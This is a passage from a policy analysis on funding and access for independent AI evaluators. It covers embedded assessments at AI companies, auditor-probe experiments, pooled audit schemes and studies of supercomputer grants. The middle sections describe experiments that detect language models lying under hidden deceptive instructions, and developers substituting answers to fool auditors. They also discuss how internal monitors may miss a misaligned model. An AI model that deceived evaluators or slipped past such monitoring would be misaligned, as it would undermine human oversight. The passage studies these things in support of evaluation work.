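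The first results show how useful this kind of access is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

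In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider could not have studied headcount or interviewed staff, even with unlimited API credits. Computing played a small part, since METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. The main input was roughly 28 person-weeks of skilled work.

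The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's reading of it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have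 six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI also approves which staff take part, can request redactions, and forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under one of the stricter conditions on its work, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

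Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an outsider cannot check these by sending prompts. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for the risks it describes. It matters less for questions about how a released product affects its users.

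Embedded evaluators have little use for public compute grants. OpenAI covers the cost of Transluce's computing and gives Apollo the computing it needs for independent tests. If a government paid instead, it would mostly save OpenAI money. The evaluators would benefit somewhat from depending less on the company for resources, but OpenAI would still control the machines and the models.

Skilled people are harder to supply. By the early 2026 estimates cited above, six people at Anthropic would be 12% to 29% of METR's staff, and six at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's. Both organizations have probably grown since, but neither could staff many such projects at once. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. It also admits that there are no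 standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Even the strongest advocates of access do not think it is enough by itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Few evaluators will ever work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, and the rest will need credits to keep testing from outside.

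### Evidence from restricted census data

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) offers some evidence that easier access to restricted material makes researchers more productive. It examines economists' access to confidential records on firms and workers held by the US Census Bureau. The arrangements look a lot like embedded evaluation. Economists must apply with a specific project, pass security checks and swear an oath of confidentiality. They then work in a secure room, and officials check their results for confidential information before releasing them.

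The number of these rooms grew to 31 between 1994 and 2019, mostly through universities. When and where they opened depended a good deal on regional balance and administrative delays, not just on which departments were most promising. Nagaraj and Tranchero used this variation to estimate the effect of access. They followed 10,060 economists who work with data, and compared changes in output after a room opened at an economist's own institution with changes at similarly ranked institutions without one.

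The number of papers using the confidential data more than doubled, but only from 0.005 per economist a year to about 0.011. Publications in leading journals rose by about 18%, or one extra paper a year for every 43 economists. Policy documents also cited the economists' work more often. Output had not been rising faster at these institutions before the rooms opened, and theoretical economists, who have little use for the data, saw no gain. Both facts suggest that the rooms caused the increase.

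But the Census Bureau supplied computing along with access, since all analysis ran on its servers, and it kept an employee on site. Economists elsewhere could already use the data by travelling to another city or working with someone who had access, so the study measures the effect of easier access. It does not compare this with other uses of the same money.

Surprisingly, most of the gain went to economists who had not published with the data themselves but had cited research based on it or had colleagues who used it. When Nagaraj and Tranchero removed everyone who had published with the data, the estimated effects shrank by only 21% to 25%. The economists who benefited indirectly seem to have picked up new topics and methods. Embedded evaluators could have a similar influence on evaluators outside the companies, but only if they can talk about what they learned. The Census Bureau's reviewers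 protect the people and firms in the records, but an AI company's reviewers also protect its competitive position and may remove the very details that other evaluators would find useful.

### How far queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested more directly whether evaluators need access or other resources. They built simulated auditors for three tasks and varied the resources each auditor had.

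Each auditor is a *probe*, a small neural network trained to turn what it can observe of a model into a verdict. The researchers varied three resources:

- **Access (ℓ):** At the lowest level the probe sees only the model's answer. It then also gets the score or the word probabilities behind the answer, followed by the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The layers come one at a time, beginning with the one nearest the output.
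- **Data (n):** This is the number of queries put to the model, or the number of recorded exchanges the probe can learn from.
- **Compute (p):** This is the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

For each combination (ℓ, n, p), the researchers trained the probe 64 times with different random choices. They mapped the best score, P(ℓ, n, p), for every combination. A *level curve* on this map joins combinations with the same score, as a contour line joins places of equal height. If one curve passes through both "little access, many queries" and "full access, few queries", an auditor can substitute one resource for the other, and the curve shows at what rate. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not change the score.

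The maps show what these probes achieved, but a better method might achieve more with the same resources. However, picking the best of 64 runs by its test score slightly inflates the results.

In the first task, the auditor estimates a model's fairness gap, which is the absolute difference between its average predictions for two groups. For example, a hiring model that recommends 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and allowed the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate.

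Extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Making the probe larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Seeing the model's internals adds little here because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it well by asking more questions. If the auditor compared the two groups' averages, with n queries split evenly between them, the standard error would be at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 with four queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000.

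**Substituted answers.** In the second task, the auditor sends a query and, to hide something, a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different query. The probe has to distinguish these replies from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen dishonest reply a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

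An auditor who saw only the answers stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries it made or how large the probe was. Averaged over all budgets, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the answer.

The researchers more or less built this result into the task. They chose substitutes that gave plausible answers with a similar degree of confidence, so an answer alone could not reveal the substitution. In practice, an auditor might also be able to send the same questions from an ordinary customer's account and compare the replies. That would take more credits but no special access. It would not work for an unreleased model, because ordinary customers cannot use it.

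The third task, detecting lies, is the most relevant to current AI systems because it uses real language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). In the training data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe's input includes the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

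| What the auditor sees | 100 recorded exchanges | 3,000 recorded exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROC scores. Thirty times as many exchanges almost made up for the missing layer, but the best result needed both the extra exchanges and the layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An evaluator may therefore need much less than full access to catch this kind of lie, and partial access should be easier to negotiate. Results also varied by model. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra exchanges could fully replace the hidden layers.

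The probes scored much lower when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something a user with harmful intentions has asked about. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under similar pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more exchanges usually made these results slightly worse, and for some lies so did extra access. The probes had probably learned features specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, and more of the same data reinforced this. Evaluators worry most about lies that nobody asked for, so here they need a better method and more varied examples.

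### What the experiments mean for grants

The paper's experiments do not measure what happens when an evaluator gets more GPU-hours, because "compute" here means only the size of the probe. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 in the main lie-detection test, but the largest probe in that test had 30,000 parameters, few enough to train on an ordinary laptop. The small gain therefore does not show that compute hardly matters.

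Most of what a compute grant would buy falls under "data" in the study by Goyal and colleagues, because API credits pay for queries. Queries were among the most valuable resources for fairness audits and were useful for lie detection, so the study supports grants more than its compute axis suggests. Goyal and colleagues also propose that auditors and companies negotiate over all the resources together, so that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals might offer more queries instead. That would be a good deal for an auditor checking fairness, but close to worthless for one trying to detect substituted answers.

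The numbers of queries are small, however. If each of the 3,000 exchanges took 500 tokens, the whole set would cost about $1.50 at $1 per million tokens, which is too little to need a government programme. The cost becomes serious only when each record is a long agent run. At the average price per attempt in the HAL study, 3,000 attempts would cost about $5,500, and testing for several kinds of lie would multiply that. Money for queries would also not supply the labels. Skilled people have to establish which replies are lies before anyone can train a probe on them.

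GPU-hours can also give evaluators access to a model's internal activity if the model is open-weight, as the four language models were. Goyal and colleagues ran the recorded exchanges through each model again and saved its internal activity. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so running it requires at least two large graphics processors, which many university groups do not own. With a closed model, no grant can give evaluators access to even the one hidden layer that helped slightly more than 2,900 extra exchanges did.

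## The case for leaving the bill to AI companies, customers and donors

Even if some evaluators need more computing power, taxpayers may not have to pay for it. AI companies profit when people trust their models, customers want to know what they are buying, and some donors care a great deal about the risks. All three groups already spend money on independent assessment.

METR is the best example for this view. Donations provide most of its funding, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. AI companies also let it use their models free of charge, and a theft in March 2026 suggests how generous that access is. An attacker stole one of METR's API keys and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, 15 times the cost of the whole HAL study. METR (2026) says it failed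 to notice partly because it often runs very large tests, and partly because free credits had no natural spending limit. An evaluator in this position has little need for a government voucher to test released models.

But METR is unusually well supported, and some of its money is public. It lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

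### What the private schemes offer

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has probably done the most to pay for new tests. It invited proposals for agent benchmarks in November 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, government testers in Britain and the United States later used benchmarks from that round, such as Cybench, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A second call, which closed in April 2025, covered harder agent benchmarks, research on how to interpret results, and better access for outside evaluators. The funder now directs applicants to its general programme on AI governance. It also supports organisations directly, for instance with a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo Research, described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*.

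The AI Safety Fund combines company and donor money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic partners set it up with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first and chose the first recipients by invitation. The fund supports research only on models that developers have already deployed, so it cannot pay for testing before release. It is also small compared with METR's funding, as METR alone raised about seven times as much in half a year.

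Anthropic pays outside organisations to build tests under a scheme announced in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*. It reviews proposals on a rolling basis and offers advice from its own experts. The announcement named no amounts or recipients. Anthropic's first priority was tests that would help it apply its own safety policy, so the scheme is partly a way of buying tests it needs. When the scheme launched, The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that it was unclear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry.

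The sums for university researchers are smaller. Arena (2026), a company that ranks AI models and began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, offers up to $50,000 per project and sometimes access to its data. It reviews proposals every quarter. A full grant would pay for five runs of PaperBench, or less than a third of the $171,000 comparison of six models described earlier. The Laude Institute's Slingshots programme offers computing and engineers as well as money. The engineers may be most useful to a small group that has computing credits but nobody to build the test.

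These schemes also reflect their funders' priorities. Open Philanthropy wanted agent benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, so a test for bias in hiring software would not have qualified. Anthropic's list is broader and includes harmful biases and tests in more languages, but a company is poorly placed to decide which faults outsiders should look for in its own product.

Customers could pay much more. Businesses spent $37 billion on AI in 2025, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, and one-thousandth of that would be $37 million a year. The businesses Fathom spoke to said they needed independent assurance but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. That problem calls for standards and accreditation rather than cheaper computing. Customers who pay may also keep the results private, for the reasons given earlier.

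Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to pay for independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company of that size can easily afford the computing. If other places pass similar laws, the case for public grants will be limited to work that no law requires, such as most university benchmarks.

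### Adoption before auditors

Omaar's objection to hiring more auditors would apply even if nobody else were willing to pay. In the same 2024 statement, reported by ITIF, Omaar said the focus on regulation would not help the United States become "a leading global adopter of AI". On this view, public money and skilled people do more good helping businesses use AI.

Evaluators and AI companies do compete for the same people. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire staff who might otherwise work at the leading developers. But if only a few hundred people do dedicated safety evaluation of the most capable models, moving them all into other jobs would barely affect AI adoption. Assessment may even speed it up, since the businesses Fathom spoke to wanted assurance they could point to.

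Few people seem to press the argument in this form today. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration favours faster adoption but also treats rigorous evaluations as a critical tool for measuring reliability, as Tech Policy Press notes. Even some of the companies that would be assessed now want public money for evaluators. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to fund independent evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, and to support new organisations that want to enter the field. Anthropic would benefit if somebody else paid, but its request still makes it harder to argue that the industry can be left to pay by itself.

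### Fees and free credits

The main objection to private payment is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. The evaluator might soften a report to win the next contract, or avoid a subject that would annoy the company. If it publishes something damaging, the company might stop giving it free compute credits.

METR and Apollo Research deal with this in nearly opposite ways. METR "does not accept compensation" for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Barnes had earlier described a looser policy that allowed donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. But METR does accept free tokens, and Barnes gave free model access as one reason it is "definitely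 not immune from conflicting incentives".

Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for its evaluations. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments outside the evaluation contract from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

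A company that pays an evaluator a fee has a contractual obligation, while a company that gives free credits can usually stop when it likes. But evaluators use fees to pay salaries, so one that loses its largest client may have to lay off staff, which gives it a strong reason to keep that client happy.

Free credits probably give companies less power over METR than one might expect. Buying ten times the amount the attacker used would cost METR $6 million, or about 8% of the commitments it had just raised. The threat of losing access to unreleased models is likely to matter more, because METR could not buy that access at any price. Small university groups are in a weaker position. Uhura tested OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits, and without them the research group would have had to find other money or drop those models from the study. A modest public grant could make such groups much less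 dependent on the companies whose models they test.

The other drawback of credits is that the company can read the test questions, but this one at least looks solvable. According to MINT Research, three Google DeepMind researchers have described a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

### Whether the payer changes the findings

There is little direct evidence on whether a developer's help affects assessments of its AI models. In principle, one could compare assessments made with and without that help. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, of which 12 involved the developer. The other three all cover open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, so if the two groups of reports differed in tone, nobody could tell whether the cause was the developer's involvement or the models.

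METR has published unwelcome conclusions about companies that give it tokens, including the suggestion that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. That is reassuring, but readers see only the criticisms that an evaluator decided to publish, and they rarely see the drafts. METR showed its account of the theft to several AI companies before publication and made what it calls minor wording changes. It deserves credit for disclosing this. There is no reason to think the changes mattered, but outsiders cannot check.

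A sponsor can also affect a result without influencing the evaluator's judgement. The first models tested on FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI created in partnership with OpenAI, scored below 2%. OpenAI then reported 25% for its o3 model. Open Philanthropy cautioned that OpenAI had run the test itself, had used much more computing power and had access to the benchmark. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the score alone could not settle whether it had.

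Advocates of reform mostly rely on evidence from other industries. An article in Tech Policy Press cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and failed to act on signs of fraud. The article also cites research that finds a systematic bias in financial auditing towards results that suit management. Enron alone is weak evidence, since a famous scandal doesn't show how often paid auditors do their job properly.

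An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is more informative. Factories there had to hire and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people re-check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

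The researchers changed several things at once, so pooled payment may explain only part of the result. Their re-checks would also be hard to copy in AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. The study is still good evidence that auditors report differently when the company no longer chooses and pays them.

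### Paying through a pool

Several proposals would apply the same idea to AI. One, published in Tech Policy Press, would have each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

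The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, published a more detailed plan in September 2026. The full memo also appears in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It asks Congress to create a nonprofit clearinghouse, overseen by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An audit would go through these steps:

1. The clearinghouse accredits auditors for particular kinds and levels of work, using standards that the federal centre has approved.
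2. A developer asks for an audit and pays a fee based on factors such as its revenue and the level of assurance it wants. Academic and public-interest developers may pay less or nothing.
3. The clearinghouse picks a qualified auditor by lottery or rotation, after excluding those with conflicts of interest. Its staff have no say in the choice.
4. The auditor does the work, and the clearinghouse pays it from the pool according to the work done, whatever fee the developer paid.
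5. The clearinghouse publishes a redacted version of the results.

Choosing auditors by lottery should reduce the pressure on them to write favorable reports. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on audits and eight auditors are qualified to do them (the figures are invented). If the developer hires its auditor directly, a harsh report could cost that auditor the whole $2 million. Under a fair lottery, each auditor would average $250,000 a year from this developer, and a harsh report would not reduce its chance of being drawn again.

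But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer could respond to a harsh report by leaving. Each auditor would then lose an average of $250,000 a year, one-eighth of what was at stake before. That is a large improvement but not complete independence. The clearinghouse would lose the developer's entire fee, so the pressure to be lenient could move from the auditors to the body that accredits them. FAS suggests making an audit a condition of selling AI to the federal government, which would make leaving more expensive, but it leaves any broader legal duty to others.

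Congress has considered something similar. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the credit rating agencies that rated their products. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a board that would assign the agencies, rather than let the companies choose them. The commission did the study but declined to create one. The existing board that inspects the auditors of public companies is a closer success. It runs on compulsory fees from those companies but does not assign auditors, so it is a precedent for the funding but not the lottery.

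The lottery also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from, and there are currently very few. Anthropic suggests a narrower version, in which government agencies would rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. This would reduce "evaluator shopping", Anthropic's term for developers seeking out the least demanding evaluators, but a short list of highly rated evaluators could make it hard for new ones to get started.

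The clearinghouse would also need public money. FAS estimates about $180 million over three years, including a $50 million seed fund that later fees should repay. FAS expects Congress to keep paying for operations until the fees cover them, and nobody knows how many developers would join.

Even a successful clearinghouse would leave two groups of evaluators short of compute. It would pay auditors only after they finished, so a small organisation might have to cover tens of thousands of dollars for agent runs upfront. It would also pay only for audits that developers had requested, which would exclude university groups that test a model because they suspect a problem.

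## Whether more computing time makes scientists produce more

There seems to be no study comparing the work of AI evaluators who received extra computing with the work of those who did not. The closest evidence comes from other scientific fields. Governments have paid for researchers' supercomputers (large clusters of linked processors that many people share) for decades, and a few economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much more research this produced.

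### The trouble with comparing users and non-users

The simplest method is to compare scientists who use supercomputers with scientists who don't. In *Peer comparison of XSEDE and NCAR publication data*, von Laszewski, Wang and colleagues ranked the citations of papers by users of two American computing services against those of other papers in the same journal. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) covers nearly every discipline and describes the combined impact of AI and supercomputers as "both real and substantial".

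Comparisons between scientists who use supercomputers and those who don't tend to overstate the effect of the computers because of selection bias. The users often have more money and more ambitious projects, and a committee has usually picked them from a pool of applicants. Suppose supercomputer users publish ten papers a year and other scientists publish five, but the users were already publishing nine before they got any computing time (the figures are invented). The difference between the groups is five papers a year, but the computing time probably added only about one.

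Selection bias can be very large. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, studied American researchers in the years when universities were buying their first computers. Over their careers, researchers who used computers collected 4.3 times as many citations as those who did not, even after adjustment for field, university, generation and number of papers. The users were already ahead before their universities had a computer, though by much less. Among papers by the same author, those that mentioned computers had only about 20% more citations. Selection may explain some of that 20% too, since a scientist with scarce computer time will probably use it on the most promising problem.

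Comparing only people who received computing time does not solve the problem, because reviewers give more time to better projects. A convincing study needs a case in which something unrelated to a project's promise decided how much time it got.

### How XSEDE shared out its machines

XSEDE, a US network of shared supercomputers, is one such case. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $257 million on it before a successor, ACCESS, replaced it in 2022. XSEDE's users included the LIGO project, which was the first to detect gravitational waves.

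Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, examined its awards from 2015 to 2022. XSEDE counted time in service units, each roughly one hour on one processor core. Awards went through four steps:

1. A researcher applied in one of four rounds a year, with a list of planned computations and timings from trial runs. The average project in the study asked for 61.5 million service units.
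2. A committee of about 60 computational scientists judged how much time each project needed. Reviewers had instructions to consider only the project's merits, and they did not learn the total demand until they had finished their individual reviews. On average they recommended 41.7 million units.
3. Staff moved awards from overbooked machines to similar ones with room to spare, until the excess demand was equal across machines.
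4. If there was still too little time, staff cut the awards with a formula. The average project ended up with 35.7 million units.

About 70% of projects succeeded in any one round, and most of the others got in later.

The formula in the last step was:

Award = [(1 − G) × Rn + (1 − G) × F × Ro] × Size(R, S)

R is the amount the committee recommended. Rn is the part for NSF-funded work, and Ro is the rest. G is a general cut, which rises until the awards fit within the machines' capacity. F gives NSF-funded work priority, and the size term cuts smaller awards less.

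A hypothetical project needs 10 million units, 6 million of them for NSF-funded work, and has invented values of 0.5 for F and 1 for the size term. In a quiet quarter, G might be 0.2, and the project would get 0.8 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 6.4 million units, or 64% of what it needs. In a busy quarter, with nothing changed except that other people want more time, G might be 0.4, and the project would get 4.8 million units, or 48%.

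Two equally good projects could get different shares of the computing time they needed because of when they applied and which machines they required. Boudou and McKeon used these differences as their experiment.

### More time, more papers

They matched each project to its publications and estimated this equation:

ln(papers) = β₀ + β₁ × (share of recommended time received) + δ × ln(recommended time) + γ × (share of NSF funding) + field and year effects + error

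The main coefficient, β₁, is the effect of getting a larger share of the time a project needed. The recommended time stands in for the project's size and promise. The equation includes NSF funding because the formula favoured projects that had it. The field and year effects restrict the comparison to projects that began in the same field in the same year.

The estimate of β₁ is 0.902. Boudou and McKeon write that an extra 10 percentage points of the recommended time led to about 15% more papers, but their coefficient implies about 9%, since e^(0.1 × 0.902) is 1.094. They seem to have divided the 146% increase from going from none of the time to all of it by ten. But effects on a logarithm compound, and ten successive increases of about 9.4% compound to 146%.

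The average project produced 6.4 papers, so 9% is about 0.6 of a paper, while 15% would have been about one. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

The smaller figure is also more believable. Projects in the main estimate received 85% of their recommended time on average, and raising that to 95% means 12% more computing. A 15% rise in papers would outpace that, which would be odd because research also takes people, ideas and months of writing. In a separate version of the analysis, Boudou and McKeon used the amount of time instead of the share, and found that 10% more time was associated with about 6% more papers.

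Most projects would have gained little from more computing time. The average project in the full sample received about 90% of what the committee thought it needed, so meeting the need in full would have added roughly 0.6 of a paper over the project's life. The gain would be much larger for projects with severe shortages. One in ten received 59% or less, and the coefficient implies that a project at 59% would have produced 45% more papers if its need had been met in full. A funder with a fixed number of hours might therefore do better to relieve the worst shortages than to give every project more.

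An extra paper was not cheap. For a project of average size, 10 points of the recommended time is about 4.2 million service units. At 0.6 of a paper, that is around 7 million units per additional paper, compared with an average of 5.6 million for the papers the projects produced overall. (Project sizes vary enormously, so these are only rough figures.)

Several checks support the idea that luck decided the shares. Once Boudou and McKeon controlled for the factors in the formula, a project's share was unrelated to the researcher's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or earlier citations. It was also unrelated to how much more the researcher had requested than the committee thought they needed.

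The study leaves out failed projects, which may bias its estimate. It began with 1,063 projects. For 113 of these, Boudou and McKeon could not match the researcher or the papers to a single project, and for another 230 they found no papers. They also removed nine with data errors. Of the remaining 711, only 523 had a comparable project in the same field and year. The estimate is too low if extra time helped projects that would otherwise have produced nothing, and too high if the time went to projects that produced nothing anyway. But 10 points more time changed a project's chance of being in the sample by only 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, so the missing projects probably don't matter much.

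Renewals are more of a worry. Researchers could apply for more time each year, and the study adds all of a project's years together. New machines had almost ended the shortage by late in the period, so a project that ran from 2018 to 2022 would have received a larger share overall than one that stopped after a year, and would also have had longer to publish. Adjusting for the total recommended time removes only part of this problem. Boudou and McKeon argue that renewals instead push the estimate down, because successful projects get larger recommendations and the formula cuts larger recommendations more. Renewals may have both effects, and it is hard to know which is stronger.

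The study also counts only papers that acknowledge XSEDE or that researchers reported to XSEDE. Someone who gets more XSEDE time might use their university's own machines less, or put aside work that needs no supercomputer. Their total output would then rise by less than 9%. Data on XSEDE papers alone can't show how much of the increase is additional.

Boudou and McKeon think XSEDE users had few alternatives, because university clusters are typically too small for this work. They contrast this with Jacob and Lefgren's study of US medical research grants, which found that winning one raised output only slightly because scientists who lost could find money elsewhere. AI evaluators are probably somewhere in between, since they can buy API credits and cloud time with any money they have. A well-funded nonprofit is probably more like the medical researchers, and a university group with no computing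 budget is probably more like the XSEDE users.

### Newer topics and fewer citations

Researchers with more computing time also seem to have changed what they worked on. Boudou and McKeon used a database of the main concepts in each paper's abstract to check how often other XSEDE researchers had used the same concepts and how recently those concepts had appeared. As with the number of papers, the figures in their text differ from what their coefficients imply.

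| What 10 points more time went with | Figure in the text | Figure implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 15% more | 9% more |
| Popularity of topics, average paper | 5% lower | 7% lower |
| Popularity of topics, least popular paper | 8% lower | 16% lower |
| Age of topics, newest paper | 4 years newer | 0.4 years newer |
| Number of concepts, average paper | 5% more | 4% more |
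| Citations, least-cited paper | No figure | 6% fewer |

Many of these changes appear only in a project's most extreme paper, and some of that is bound to happen by chance, because a project with more papers has more chances to include an unusual or rarely cited one. Projects with larger recommendations published more, and their topics extended further towards both the less popular and the more popular, which is a sign of this effect. But the average paper also moved towards less popular topics and covered slightly more concepts, which chance would not explain. The shift is probably real but smaller than the most extreme papers suggest.

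Neither the average paper's citations nor the standing of the journals changed significantly. Only the least-cited paper did clearly worse. A later version of the study, a chapter in the 2026 Boston University dissertation *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, presents the fall in citations as a possible trade-off between novelty and impact. The 2024 numbers are also too imprecise to establish that, since they are consistent with 10 points more time cutting average citations by 6.5% or raising them by nearly 2%.

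A funder might be pleased if evaluators reacted the same way, but citations are a poor guide to the value of testing a model in languages, or for faults, that few others study.

### The first computers at 184 universities

The XSEDE study measures what happens when people who already have a lot of computing get a bit more. Aldighieri and Malpassi looked at a much larger change, the arrival of a university's first computer. They traced 2,200 installations at 184 American research universities, where first computers arrived between 1951 and 1969, and linked them to publication records. (They did part of the analysis with computing from the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, so a public compute grant helped to produce some of the evidence on compute grants.)

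Early computers were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million in today's money. New York University got one in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago didn't get one until 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Researchers had little access to machines elsewhere, so what they could compute depended largely on where they worked.

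Comparing universities before and after they installed a computer could still mislead, because a university that is buying a computer may also be growing in other ways. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also compared fields within each university. They searched papers from 1940 to 1944 for signs of calculation by hand or with mechanical devices. Fields with many such papers, such as numerical analysis, should gain the most from a computer.

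This is a triple-difference design because it combines three comparisons: before and after, universities with a computer and those still waiting, and fields that relied on calculation and those that did not. With invented figures for the growth in papers, it works like this:

| | Fields that relied on calculation | Other fields | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a new computer | +30% | +10% | 20 points |
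| University still waiting | +12% | +7% | 5 points |

The estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 points. The 5 points at the waiting university show how much faster the calculating fields were growing anyway.

Written as an equation for subject s at university u in year t, the design is:

output(u, s, t) = Σ βₖ × [k years since installation] × [subject relied on calculation] + university-year effects + subject-year effects + university-subject effects + error

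Each βₖ is the extra output of the calculating subjects k years after the computer arrived. The university-year effects remove anything that raised output across a whole university, such as a large donation. The subject-year effects remove national booms in a subject, such as a surge of money for physics, and the university-subject effects remove a department's lasting strengths.

Ten years after computers were installed, physical-science subjects that had relied on calculation were publishing about 15% more, relative to other subjects, than they would have without them. In the social sciences the increase was about 10%. Citations per paper rose by about 22% in the physical sciences and 32% in the social sciences. Before the computers arrived, the subjects that relied on calculation and those that didn't had been almost level. Results in the life and health sciences were too noisy to show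 a clear effect. The method had little chance of finding one there, because early reliance on calculation poorly predicted who later used computers.

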